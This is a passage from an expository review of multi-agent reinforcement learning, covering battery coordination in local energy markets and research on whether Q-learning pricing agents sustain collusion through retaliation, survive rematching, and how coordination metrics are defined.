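May and Musilek left the grid out of the reward. They used a year of hourly data to simulate 17 buildings with solar panels and batteries in ALEX, the local market that Zhang had helped develop. Each building tries only to minimise its own electricity bill. The local price depends on each hour's supply and demand, and always stays between the grid's buying and selling prices.

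The program calculates the buildings' battery policies instead of having the buildings learn them by trial and error. It starts with random policies, picks one building and finds the policy that would minimise that building's bill if the others kept their policies. It then does the same for the next building, and continues until the policies barely change. The result is close to a Nash equilibrium. To make the calculation manageable, the program divides each battery's charge into 40 levels and sets bids and offers with a price formula from Zhang's earlier experiments.

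May and Musilek compared this market with buildings that didn't use their batteries and with buildings that used them to smooth their own demand without trading:

| Measure for the whole community | Batteries unused | Each building smooths its own demand | ALEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily import (kWh) | 258.5 | 214.8 | 202.7 |
| Average daily export (kWh) | 77.5 | 26.5 | 12.5 |
| Average daily peak (kW) | 25.6 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
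| Highest peak of the year (kW) | 49.1 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Ramping, a measure of hour-to-hour change | 4.28 | 2.87 | 2.84 |

Compared with smoothing by each building, ALEX cut exports by more than half, because a building with surplus energy could sell it to a neighbour that had room in its battery. The average daily peak fell by less than 3% and ramping by about 1%, while the highest peak of the year did not change. The community also used about 5% more energy overall under ALEX than with its batteries unused, because batteries lose energy when they charge and discharge.

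A changing price can prevent the avalanche effect in this market. If many batteries charge at noon, the local price at noon rises, and another hour may be cheaper for the next building that recalculates its policy. This works partly because only one building changes its policy at a time, whereas buildings that learned simultaneously might all switch hours together. The calculation also uses perfect forecasts of each building's generation and demand. May and Musilek show that self-interested buildings can balance their demand well, but not that independent learners would find such a balance.

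The result does not depend on threats either. Each building's policy responds only to the time and its own battery charge, so no building can punish another. Each policy is close to the best response to the others, so the buildings are not giving up gains for the common good. They coordinate because prices make it profitable, and some of the coordination among MARLEM's agents could arise in the same way without a bonus.

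#### Replacing the calculation with learning

May (2024), in *Automated Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources using Local Energy Markets*, trained agents for the same 17 buildings using a version of PPO with memory of earlier hours. Each agent observes the time, its own net demand and battery charge, the last price, and the total quantities that all buildings bid for and offered in the last round. These totals are a form of shared signal, but the reward includes no term for the grid.

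The agents start from a simple rule that uses each battery to cover its own building's needs, and they learn adjustments to it. An agent's reward depends on how its bill compares with what it would be under the simple rule. May reports that the trained policies come close to a Nash equilibrium and make the community's demand less variable over several timescales, without the agents using forecasts or sharing information while they run.

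Training is less decentralised, because all 17 agents pool their experience to train one neural network, and each then runs its own copy. Pooling requires private data from every building, so the agents do not learn independently. The setup does show that agents with identical policies need not all act at the same time, since differences in their demand and battery charge can lead them to different actions.

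### Homes that rehearse together

Charbonnier (2023), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the coordination of residential energy flexibility*, studied homes with electric vehicles, electric heating and appliances that can run at different times. Ordinary independent learners failed to coordinate when each saw only part of the system. Charbonnier therefore trained the agents in a central simulation before running them separately. Once the agents are trained, the homes do not need to communicate.

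In one version of the rehearsal, an optimisation program with full information about every home works out good joint schedules, and the agents learn from these instead of from their own trial and error. This solves a problem early in training, when an independent learner rarely sees what a sensible action would achieve because its neighbours are still acting badly.

The other version uses a central critic that learns how each home's actions affect the reward of the whole system. To keep this manageable, the critic combines separate estimates for each home. With four or more homes, this version performed about as well as learning from the optimiser, and with 30 homes it was 34 times as fast. Its computing time grew only in proportion to the number of homes.

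Cooperating homes made voltage problems on the network less likely even when their training did not include voltage. When Charbonnier included it, these problems could become 43% less likely than among uncoordinated homes, but other costs rose.

Charbonnier's independent learners failed while APPO succeeded in MARLEM, but the two studies used different learning algorithms, rewards and equipment, so their results may not conflict. In both studies, some independent learners failed where agents with a central critic did well.

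Some researchers add a permanent layer of coordination. Salazar-Peña and colleagues cite *Arbitrage Tactics in the Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as an example of a design in which an upper-level agent learns to coordinate households. They object that such designs often move back towards central control. *A Hierarchical MARL-Based Approach for Coordinated Retail P2P Trading* (2026) combines local trading with participation in the wholesale market.

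### Who would pay the bonus

The cooperation bonus in MARLEM is a number of points that a program adds to the reward during training. The owner of a real battery would receive only the money from its trades, and could retrain the battery's agent to maximise profit alone. If this earned more while the other agents continued to support the grid, other owners would have reason to do the same.

ALEX largely avoids this problem because its agents already try to minimise their owners' bills. In designs that require more of the agents, someone has to turn the points into payments. Charbonnier concludes that markets need further mechanisms to reward everyone who cooperates. Salazar-Peña and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage owners to include a cooperation factor in their trading software, and that tariffs reward equipment for operating in line with the grid's needs. Under such a tariff,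 owners would benefit financially from helping the grid, much as they do in ALEX.

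## Does the response to a price cut deter undercutting?

Retaliation deters undercutting if every way of undercutting leaves the seller worse off. Calvano and colleagues tested one way, forcing a seller to cut its price for a single period, and found that the cut nearly always lost the seller money. Later work has raised doubts about whether the rival's reaction is a punishment at all, and whether a seller that planned its undercutting better would also lose.

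### Price rises start the same price war

Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that a price war breaks out when a trained seller raises its price as well as when it cuts it.

A seller shouldn't need to punish a rival for raising its price. Suppose sellers A and B both charge 1.78 and A raises its price to about 1.93. A's profit for that period falls from 0.323 to 0.26 and B's rises to 0.40, yet B typically responds by cutting its own price.

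Some sellers also settle at outcomes worse for them than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from those outcomes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a version in which Epivent and Lambin shifted the list of prices below the Nash price, and the sellers then punished price increases towards it. The reaction seems to preserve whatever prices a pair has settled on, high or low.

Epivent and Lambin accept that a price war after a price increase can be part of an equilibrium, although it has no counterpart in documented human collusion. In Abreu's penal codes, too, any departure from the agreed path can set off a punishment. A seller that undercuts and then faces low prices loses just as much whether or not a price increase would have led to the same response. Price wars after increases therefore make it harder to infer that those after cuts are meant to punish undercutting, but they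 don't show that undercutting is profitable.

### The same prices from different strategies

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, cut the pricing game down to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. If both sellers charge the high price, each earns 0.3375. If both charge the low price, each earns 0.2229. A seller that undercuts alone earns 0.3679 and leaves its rival with 0.1180. A policy has to name a price for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous period, so there are only 16 policies and 256 pairs of them, few enough to check every one.

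One of these policies, called "win-stay, lose-shift", charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. Suppose both sellers use it and a researcher forces A to charge the low price once. Both sellers charge the low price in the next period, then return to the high price. A gains 0.0304 from the cut and then loses 0.1146, so the cut is unprofitable unless A is very impatient (δ below about 0.27). For more patient sellers, this is a true equilibrium in which the punishment deters undercutting.

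Now suppose the sellers use these policies instead:

| What happened last period | A now charges | B now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged high | High | High |
| Only A charged low | Low | Low |
| Only B charged low | High | High |
| Both charged low | High | High |

If the researcher forces A to cut its price, exactly the same prices follow as before, and A loses the same amount. But A never reacts when B undercuts. B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per period, 9% more than it earns by cooperating, so nothing deters B from undercutting and the pair is not in equilibrium.

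Forcing B to cut its price would immediately expose the problem. The example shows that prices can drop and recover after one seller's cut even when one of the two sellers could exploit the other. It doesn't show that impulse-response tests are useless. Den Boer and colleagues argue that researchers should also test permanent price rises and cuts, define a punishment scheme formally, and count how many individual sessions meet the definition. Average price paths can hide sessions that behave differently, although Calvano and colleagues also report the share of price cuts that were unprofitable.

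When the same researchers trained Q-learning sellers on the two-price game, 41% of 1,000 sessions ended with both sellers using win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2.4% ended with both using a permanent trigger, and 3.6% with both always charging the low price. The remaining sessions, about 53%, ended in pairs of policies that were not equilibria. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing came from something other than an equilibrium with punishments.

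These proportions may not carry over to the game with 15 prices, where the number of possible policy pairs has 530 digits and nobody can list the equilibria. It is much easier to take one trained pair and calculate what each seller could gain by departing from its policy.

### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made this calculation and ran several other tests for 1,024 pairs trained on the 15-price game. They froze every policy first, so no seller could learn during a test. The pairs' collusion index averaged 0.668, with a standard deviation of 0.184.

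Almost all of the pairs showed the familiar pattern. After the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both sellers later returned to their usual price or cycle of prices. When the researchers instead forced one seller up to the monopoly price, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, from a usual level of 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered in the same way. This agrees with Epivent and Lambin's findings.

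#### Why prices come back

Once the policies are frozen, nothing in the game is random. Each period's two prices determine both sellers' next prices, which are the next state. Since there are only 225 states, the game must return to one it has already visited within 225 periods, and from then on it repeats the same sequence forever. This repeating sequence is called an attractor, and the states that lead to it make up its basin. A constant pair of prices is an attractor with one state.

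A pair therefore always returns to some cycle after a forced price cut. Of the 1,024 pairs, 914 have a single attractor whose basin is all 225 states, so they return to their usual prices after a cut, a rise, or any other disturbance. A return to the old prices would be evidence of how the sellers respond only if a pair had several attractors, because the cut might then push it from one basin into another.

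To see how much of this comes from training, the researchers filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers from the same range as the trained values and repeated the test:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that return to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Average periods needed to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
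| Returns that end above 0.3 on the collusion index | 94.2% | 68.2% |

After a price cut, even sellers with no strategy return to their old prices in most trials, so a return alone is weak evidence that sellers have learned to punish and forgive. Training does make the return faster, more reliable and more likely to end at a high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the single attractor as the pivotal result of their audit. It means that the return of prices after a cut is not evidence of punishment, but it is not evidence against punishment either. When both sellers use win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price game, there is also a single attractor, and every disturbance leads back to the high price within two periods. The pair is still in equilibrium, because an undercutter loses more during the return than it gained from the cut. Whether a threat deters undercutting depends on the profits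 during the return, which can't be determined from where prices end up.

#### Facing a partner that really punishes

In another test, the researchers paired each trained seller with a scripted partner that cooperates until it is undercut and then charges the Nash price forever. They started each 50-period match at the cooperative price because, from a random starting state, the first price the partner observed would usually trigger the punishment immediately.

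Of the 2,048 trained sellers, 1,577 (77%) undercut this partner within four periods and never cooperated again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the sellers have no working model of their opponent, since they abandon an arrangement the partner would have kept to. Across nine scripted partners, some punishing and some not, the collusion index averaged only 0.155.

This is good evidence that the sellers have not learned a general lesson such as "undercutting brings retaliation". It is weaker evidence on whether their original partners' reactions deter them. If the scripted partner's cooperative price differs from the one the seller is used to, the seller starts in a state where it had little practice, and its undercut may just result from a poorly learned entry in its table. A seller whose learning is frozen also can't learn from the punishment that follows.

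Sellers' reactions had an average rank correlation of only 0.18 with the prices that would earn them the most in a single period, and the correlations for individual sellers ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. This shows how irregular the policies are away from the usual prices. But a seller carrying out a punishment need not charge the price that is best for that period, so a low correlation is only weak evidence against a threat of punishment.

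Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked whether a seller that remembers only one period of prices has a table too small to represent a punishment. They wrote two punishing policies by hand in a table of the same size. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and otherwise cooperates. The second follows the same rule, but once it has charged the Nash price it continues to do so, using its own last price as a record that the rival undercut. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, the first policy punished for exactly five periods and the second punished permanently. The table can therefore represent a punishment rule, but this check does not show whether a seller could learn one by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues had already explained why a permanent trigger would not survive a long period of exploration.

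### What undercutting earns

The most direct evidence on deterrence comes from two profit calculations on the same frozen pairs. The first repeats the one-period test. On average, a forced cut raises the seller's profit by 0.035 in the period when it happens and lowers its discounted profit afterwards by 0.208, for a net loss of 0.173. The cut is unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). In the other 78, the rival reacts, but too mildly to cancel the gain.

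The second calculation lets the seller choose any plan. If B's policy is frozen, A faces an ordinary Markov decision process with 225 states, and dynamic programming can solve it exactly. Write f(s) for the price B charges in state s. The most that A can earn from that state onwards is

V(s) = max over a of [profit(a, f(s)) + δ × V(a, f(s))]

where a is A's price and the pair (a, f(s)) is the next state. Solving this equation for all 225 states at once gives A's best possible policy against B, with every one of B's reactions taken into account.

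A seller's best response earns 17.5% more than its learned policy on average, with a median gain of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers already play a best response, and both sellers do so in only one pair.

#### How both results can be true

The one-period test forces A to cut its price, then lets A's learned policy set prices from the next period on. That policy usually lowers A's price again in the next period and then raises it slowly, so some of A's loss comes from the prices it sets after the forced cut. The optimal plan instead sets A's price in every period.

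Suppose, with invented reactions, that both sellers normally charge 1.78 and that B's frozen policy answers a cut to 1.62 by charging 1.54. So far this is the usual retaliation. Suppose also that if A then charges 1.58, an odd entry in B's table sends B up to 1.85, and that B stays at 1.85 as long as A charges 1.66. A can plan for this:

| Period | A charges | B charges | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
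| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 0.246 |
| 3 onwards | 1.66 | 1.85 | 0.383 |

At δ = 0.95, the plan is worth 0.355 + 0.95 × 0.246 + 0.95² × 0.383 / 0.05, or about 7.50, compared with 6.46 for staying at 1.78. A gains 16%, even though B's retaliation cost A money in period 2. If A had gone back to its learned policy after period 1, it would never have reached the profitable state.

Odd entries of this kind are to be expected because, as exploration fades, the sellers spend nearly all their time around their usual prices, and the rest of the table keeps values based on a few old visits. For the same reason, neither seller finds the other's weak spots. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the result to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are right about everything that happens but untested about everything else. They suggest that the coupling Banchio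 and Mantegazza describe could lead the sellers to such an outcome.

#### The conflict with the earlier figures

Calvano and colleagues found that both sellers played a best response at their usual prices in about half of sessions, with an average loss of only 0.2%. They concluded that an opponent, however smart, had very little scope to exploit a trained seller.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think Calvano and colleagues calculated only how much a seller could gain by changing its price once and then following its own learned policy, and only in the states that the pair normally visits. If no single change could raise the seller's profit in any of the 225 states, then a longer series of changes could not raise it either. But this does not follow if the check covers only the usual states. In the example above, A has to charge 1.58 and then 1.66 in states the pair does not normally reach.

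It is unclear from the original article whether Calvano and colleagues evaluate a fixed policy or search for the best one. They obtain their values by solving a system of linear equations, which is how one evaluates a fixed policy, and a search for the best policy would not normally be linear. But they describe the result as a best response to the rival's final strategy.

The figures that Calvano and colleagues report are compatible with the larger gains if their average loss of 1.8% over all 225 states is the loss from a single wrong price, because such losses can accumulate. At δ = 0.95, an improvement that a seller can repeat in every period is worth 20 times as much as a one-time improvement, so a plan that did just under 0.9% better at each step would gain about 17.5% in all. If Calvano and colleagues instead computed full best responses, the two sets of results conflict, and the difference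 would have to come from how the sellers were trained.

Training accounts for part of the gap. In the five extra pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained under the original stopping rule, the one-period cut was always unprofitable, and the average gain from the best policy fell to 10.4%. The two papers disagree about how often a fully trained pair has nothing to gain, and five pairs are too few to settle that.

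The disagreement also affects whether collusion in these pairs counts as genuine or spurious, a distinction Calvano and colleagues drew in 2023. In the typical audited pair, it is genuine if undercutting means a single price cut and spurious if undercutting means the best available plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete. As of early December 2026, Calvano and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

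### How much the simple threat explains

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso correctly describe the one-period cut as a deviation that no optimiser would choose, but Q-learning sellers are not optimisers of that kind. When they explore, they charge one random price and then usually return to the price with the highest estimated value, which is very close to what the one-period test does. Retaliation may therefore discourage the experiments these sellers make, even though it would not stop a seller that could plan ahead. However, the test uses the final policies, and the rival may have reacted differently earlier in training.

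A seller can find a better plan without dynamic programming. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, took trained sellers from the same pricing game, froze one seller's policy and let the other learn again. The retrained seller learned to exploit its partner's collusive policy with a strategy more complex than a single price cut. Retraining brought no such gain when the sellers had been pricing competitively. Trial and error can evidently find the profitable plans if the partner's policy stays fixed for long enough. During joint training that policy keeps changing, and by the time it settles both sellers have nearly stopped exploring.

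Courthoud also trained sellers that could see only their own past prices. They still kept prices high, and a seller that cut its price went on to charge low prices afterwards, which Courthoud calls self-punishment. Because these sellers could not see a rival's price cut, they could not retaliate against it. If one seller's policy is frozen at a constant high price, the other could undercut it in every period without consequence. A one-period test might still record a loss, but the undercutter's own later behaviour would cause all of it, which makes this the clearest case of a price cut that is unprofitable without any threat of retaliation.

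#### Sellers that use neural networks

The audit covers only tabular Q-learning, with one demand formula and one discount factor. Evidence from a more advanced method is mixed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic sellers, which can charge any price in a range and use neural networks instead of a table. Each new observation also changes their estimates for similar prices, and they aim to maximize average profit, without discounting future profits.

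In 36% of the simulations, the sellers learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable, after about 50,000 periods instead of roughly a million. This supports the view that learning programs can learn to punish undercutting, and that they need not be slow or crude to do it. In most simulations, however, single deviations went unpunished or were not punished enough. Where punishments did not support the high prices, a profitable deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent. A learning program could easily miss such a small gain, so prices could stay high with hardly any deterrence. These results concern one-period deviations, and a longer plan might earn more, as it does against the tabular sellers.

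#### Whether a firm would use such a seller

Deterrence also depends on what kind of rival a firm expects to meet. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published online in June 2026, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that don't matter to the firm. At δ = 0.95, a firm's earnings after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of its discounted profit, but the sellers take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. A firm starting with an untrained program would have no reason to care whether its threats eventually worked. The objection applies less to Frick's sellers, which don't discount future profit, although at one period per hour even they would need about six years.

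The 2022 version also matched Q-learning against Exp3, a simple rule that gradually favours the prices that have earned the most. With δ at 0.9999, a Q-learning seller captured 49% of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit against another Q-learner but only 26% against Exp3, which captured 62%. On this evidence, a competitor would do better to choose Exp3 against a Q-learner that is still in training. The comparison covers about 84,500 periods, and at the end the Q-learner was still choosing more than 70% of its prices at random. It therefore does not show whether undercutting is profitable against a seller that has already learned to retaliate.

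## Does coordination survive a change of partner?

Pairing trained sellers with new partners is another way to find out what they have learned. If a seller has learned a general strategy, such as keeping the price high and cutting it only when undercut, it should also do well with a seller from another training run that has learned the same strategy. In the two-price game, any two sellers that use win-stay, lose-shift return to the high price within two periods, whichever runs they come from. But if two sellers have only developed habits that suit each other, those habits may be useless with a new partner, as when an agent that always sends 0 meets one that always sends 1.

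Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare testing sellers with their training partners or with new ones to laboratory experiments in which people play either with the same partner throughout or with strangers. Impulse-response tests use the same-partner design because they keep each seller with the partner it trained with, so they can't separate what one seller has learned from what works only within the pair.

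### Three rematching experiments

Calvano and colleagues (2020) paired their sellers with new partners after the policies had stabilised. They turned off random exploration but let the sellers keep updating their estimates. At first the sellers kept trying prices that had worked with their old partners, and the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit. When Calvano and colleagues turned exploration back on, profits returned to their original level.

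These sellers were still learning, so the results reflect both what they had learned before the new pairing and how they adapted to it. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) removed the adaptation by freezing the policies after training. They trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, with 20 possible prices, and then rematched sellers whose training had differed only in the random seed. Profits fell to the Nash level on average and did not recover, however long the frozen policies ran. When the new rival also had different costs, the profit index fell by 72% on average, and the seller with the lower costs kept most of what remained.

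Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test with 2,000 random matchings among their 1,024 pairs:

| Experiment | Prices on the list | Learning after rematching | Measure | With training partner | With stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | 15 | On | Profit index | 85% | About 20% at first |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | 20 | Off | Profit index | 70–87% | About 0% |
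| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 15 | Off | Price index | 0.669 | 0.134 |

The first and last results are similar when both are expressed as profit. A price index of 0.134 corresponds to an average price of about 1.53. If both sellers charged that price, they would capture about 22% of the extra profit available, compared with 20% in the first experiment.

In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, rematched sellers' prices averaged near the Nash level, but the sellers did not all charge the Nash price. Some ended at the bottom of the price list while others were spread widely above it, and 7.4% of matchings had an average price below Nash. The sellers failed to coordinate not only because they were used to different prices, since the index was still only 0.138 when both came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

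### Why the policies do not fit together

Eschenbaum and colleagues examined two pairs of sellers that had settled on the same high price. After a forced price cut, the two pairs took very different paths back to it. When the researchers put one seller from each pair together, the new pair could reach several outcomes, none of them the high price. The researchers describe this as overfitting, which means learning the details of the training partner's behaviour instead of a more general strategy.

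Suppose two pairs of sellers both charge 1.78 but return to that price differently after a price war. The first pair goes through 1.55, 1.62 and 1.70, and the second through 1.58 and 1.66. If a seller from the first pair is matched with one from the second, and they charge 1.62 and 1.58, both are in a state they may not have visited since early in training. Their next prices depend on old estimates and could lead to almost any prices after that.

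Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace the problem to fading exploration, which also leaves weak spots in the sellers' policies. Most of each policy is effectively untrained because it covers prices the sellers rarely visit.

"Untrained" is a slight exaggeration for the original game, where each cell gets about 20 random visits. At a learning rate of 0.15, 20 updates leave only about 4% of the starting estimate (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04). But most of those visits happen while the rival is also choosing at random, so the estimates are out of date once the rival stops doing so.

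#### A test with longer price lists

If this explanation is right, a longer price list should weaken coordination, because it spreads the same amount of training over more states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs for two million periods at each of several list lengths. The average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The standard deviation across pairs also fell, from 0.13 to less than 0.003.

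Klein found a similar sensitivity among sellers that take turns, which settle into price cycles more often as the list gets longer.

The results for the longest lists have a simpler explanation, however, because sellers with 200 prices seem to finish training roughly where they started. This would also explain why all the pairs end up so close together. With 200 prices, a seller's table has 40,000 states and eight million cells, four times the number of training periods. The starting estimates assume a rival that picks prices at random, and the best price against such a rival is about 1.58, or 0.23 on the collusion index. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) report a similar starting value of 0.25 for an untrained seller in their version with 33 prices.

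This fits the claim that most of the table remains untrained, but it is weak evidence about coordination because these sellers may not have had time to learn to coordinate. The audit's price index of 0.24 for 100 prices corresponds to a profit index of only about 37%, whereas Calvano and colleagues found 70% when sellers trained until their policies were stable. Much of the decline therefore probably comes from stopping training early.

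### An older problem in multi-agent learning

Computer scientists measured the same kind of failure before economists tested for it in pricing. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of independent learners in simple video games, changing only the random seed between runs. They then paired every first player with every second player and recorded the scores in a table they called a joint policy correlation matrix.

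Researchers who study zero-shot coordination, in which agents must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without practising together, use a similar table. The self-play score is the average for agents that trained together, and the cross-play score is the average for agents from different runs. The cross-play gap is the difference:

cross-play gap = average self-play score − average cross-play score

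Suppose three training runs each produce a seller A and a seller B, and the table shows the profit index for each combination:

| | B from run 1 | B from run 2 | B from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from run 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A from run 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| A from run 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, (0.85 + 0.90 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.85. The cross-play score is the average of the other six values, 1.20 / 6 = 0.20, so the gap is 0.65. Lanctot and colleagues divide the gap by the self-play score to get a proportional loss, which here is 0.65 / 0.85, or 76%.

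In a laser tag game, where players score by hitting each other with a beam, the loss was 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest, where players saw less of their surroundings. In a game where players only collected apples, the loss was 0.3%, presumably because they had no need to coordinate. Agents that trained against a mixture of earlier policies, instead of a single partner, lost only 5% to 15% in laser tag.

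These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 80% fall in the pricing audit. The collusion index counts only what sellers gain above the competitive level, whereas the laser tag loss is a share of the whole score. A fall in the index from 85% to 20% is a loss of about 23% of total profit.

Some current methods do well with unfamiliar partners. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested Other-Play, a method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. They trained agents to play Yokai, a cooperative card game, using 22 versions of the program that differed in details, to imitate the work of independent developers. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. This result covers only competent agents, because the researchers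 had discarded 11 of the versions for scoring below 5 in self-play.

Other-Play is also an easier case than a market of unfamiliar agents, because every agent uses the same method. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) criticizes cross-play within one method as too lenient and adds 40 partners trained by other methods. Rematching identical Q-learners is a similarly lenient test, and the pricing sellers still fail it.

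### Reasons to fail with a stranger

A seller that fails to coordinate with a stranger may still have had a real strategy. People's arrangements can also depend on who is involved. Two firms that have spent years learning to interpret each other's price changes may have an effective cartel, even though a newcomer would not understand their signals.

Sellers can also sustain the same high price with different punishment rules. One seller might punish any price below 1.85, while another usually charges 1.78. Each may deter its own partner from undercutting, but they would start a price war if matched with each other. Matching only sellers that usually charge the same price removes this conflict, though their rules may still differ in other ways. The rematching results are therefore evidence against the sellers having learned a general strategy that works with any cooperative rival. They do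 not show whether retaliation deterred undercutting within the original pair.

Arslan and colleagues trained sellers in groups of four, some with a permanent partner and others randomly re-paired about every 50 periods. When they froze ordinary Q-learners and paired them with strangers, those that had kept one partner lost 0.28 on the profit index, while those that had changed partners regularly lost 0.18. The difference of 0.10 was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Much of the loss after rematching may therefore come from meeting any unfamiliar seller rather than from losing a particular partner.

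### Sellers that pass by ignoring their rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues made high prices survive rematching by letting each seller see only its own last price. In the settings where these sellers learned to keep prices high, mainly those with higher costs, they did almost exactly as well with new partners as with the ones they had trained with.

Once its policy is frozen, a seller that cannot see its rival's price follows the same sequence of prices whoever the rival is. When Arslan and colleagues swapped partners within their groups of four, sellers that had kept one partner until then lost 0.33 on the profit index if they could see their rival's price, but only 0.02 if they could not.

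These sellers pass the test even though, like the ones Courthoud trained, they can't retaliate, so passing doesn't show that a seller has learned to reward and punish. Passing still matters to buyers, who would keep paying high prices after the sellers changed partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that competing firms could produce this result by agreeing on how to design their programs, including what the programs observe, and then training them separately. An investigator would then have to look for coordination among the designers.

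### Sellers that keep learning

Tests in which the pricing programs stop learning are of little use for predicting how firms will behave if their programs keep learning after they enter the market. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that rematched sellers eventually restored much of their collusion if they kept updating their estimates, but this took so many periods that they doubt it is feasible in practice. Calvano and colleagues tracked their own sellers' recovery over 40,000 periods, or almost 14 months if prices changed every 15 minutes.

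*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) likewise describes Q-learning as too slow to learn in real time in actual markets, so firms often train such programs beforehand. Faster methods could weaken this argument, since the neural-network sellers that Frick studied began raising prices as soon as they were allowed to.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), Luo, Schoepflin and Wang asked whether firms would choose programs that return to high prices within a realistic time. Each simulated firm picks a type of pretrained Q-learning policy and a learning rate, and its program is then paired with one from a different training run. Without further learning, such a pair can earn less than the competitive profit. When both firms chose policies that had colluded in training and a high learning rate of 0.5, the profit index reached about 70% within 10,000 periods, or roughly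 three months at 15 minutes per period. This was an equilibrium, since neither firm could gain by changing only its own choice. In another equilibrium, where firms mixed several types of program, the index was about 50%.

The pretraining may have contributed little to this recovery. Sellers that began with random policies and used the same high learning rate reached about 65% against each other, although most pretrained sellers could exploit them. All of these sellers began with optimistic estimates, which can keep prices high even without a threat of punishment. Collusion was lower with more pessimistic estimates. It largely disappeared when one firm had lower costs than the other, because that firm did better by competing.

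### Changing partners during training

A marketplace that pairs sellers could also change the pairings before any pair has settled. In the experiment by Arslan and colleagues, keeping the same partner throughout raised the profit index by an average of 0.27 over 8,000 training periods. Each seller had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the price. Ordinary Q-learners showed a similar increase of 0.31.

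By the end of training, the increase with permanent partners was 0.52 among sellers that couldn't see their rival's price. Among those that could, it was 0.15, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Permanent partners therefore made the clearest difference where retaliation was impossible. This fits Banchio and Mantegazza's account of coupling, in which the sellers' estimates become correlated. But the researchers found mixed evidence when they looked directly for matching estimates. In ordinary Q-learners that couldn't see rivals' prices, about half of the similarity between partners' tables of estimates also appeared in pairs that had never met.

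### Energy agents with new neighbours

Salazar-Peña and colleagues, May and Musilek, and Charbonnier do not appear to have tested their energy agents with partners from other training runs. Such a test would be straightforward in MARLEM. Researchers could train the eight agents several times with different random seeds, replace the hospital's agent with its counterpart from another run, and measure the effect on the grid and on each agent's profit.

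If the agents coordinate through shared signals, the new hospital agent should do about as well as the old one, since congestion means the same thing in every run. If they have instead learned to name particular neighbours as preferred trading partners, the newcomer may name an agent that does not name it back, and both would lose their priority in the market. A successful swap would not by itself show that the agents respond to congestion, because an agent that responded only to the time of day would pass just as easily.

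## Do energy-market coordination scores measure cooperation?

Without results from tests that swap agents' partners, the case that energy agents cooperate rests on market-wide measures, such as how closely supply matches demand and how much energy neighbours trade with each other. *MARLEM* defines these measures, and Salazar-Peña and colleagues use them to compare independent learners with centrally controlled agents. The measures describe outcomes, and agents can reach the same outcome whether or not they take account of each other.

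### What the formulas count

The coordination score is based on the gap between the energy that agents buy and the energy they sell:

imbalance = |energy bought − energy sold| / grid capacity

coordination score = 1 − imbalance

Suppose that in one hour the agents buy 300 kWh and sell 120 kWh on a grid with a capacity of 1,800. The imbalance is 180 / 1,800 = 0.1, so the score is 0.9. Doubling the grid's capacity would raise the score to 0.95 without any change in the agents' orders. If nobody traded, both totals would be zero and the score would be a perfect 1, even if some agents were short of energy while others had solar power to spare.

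The published formula does not specify whose purchases and sales count. It presumably counts only the agents', because including the network operator's would make total purchases equal total sales, and the score would always be 1. The operator fills every order that the agents cannot match among themselves, so the gap between the agents' purchases and sales equals their net exchange with the operator.

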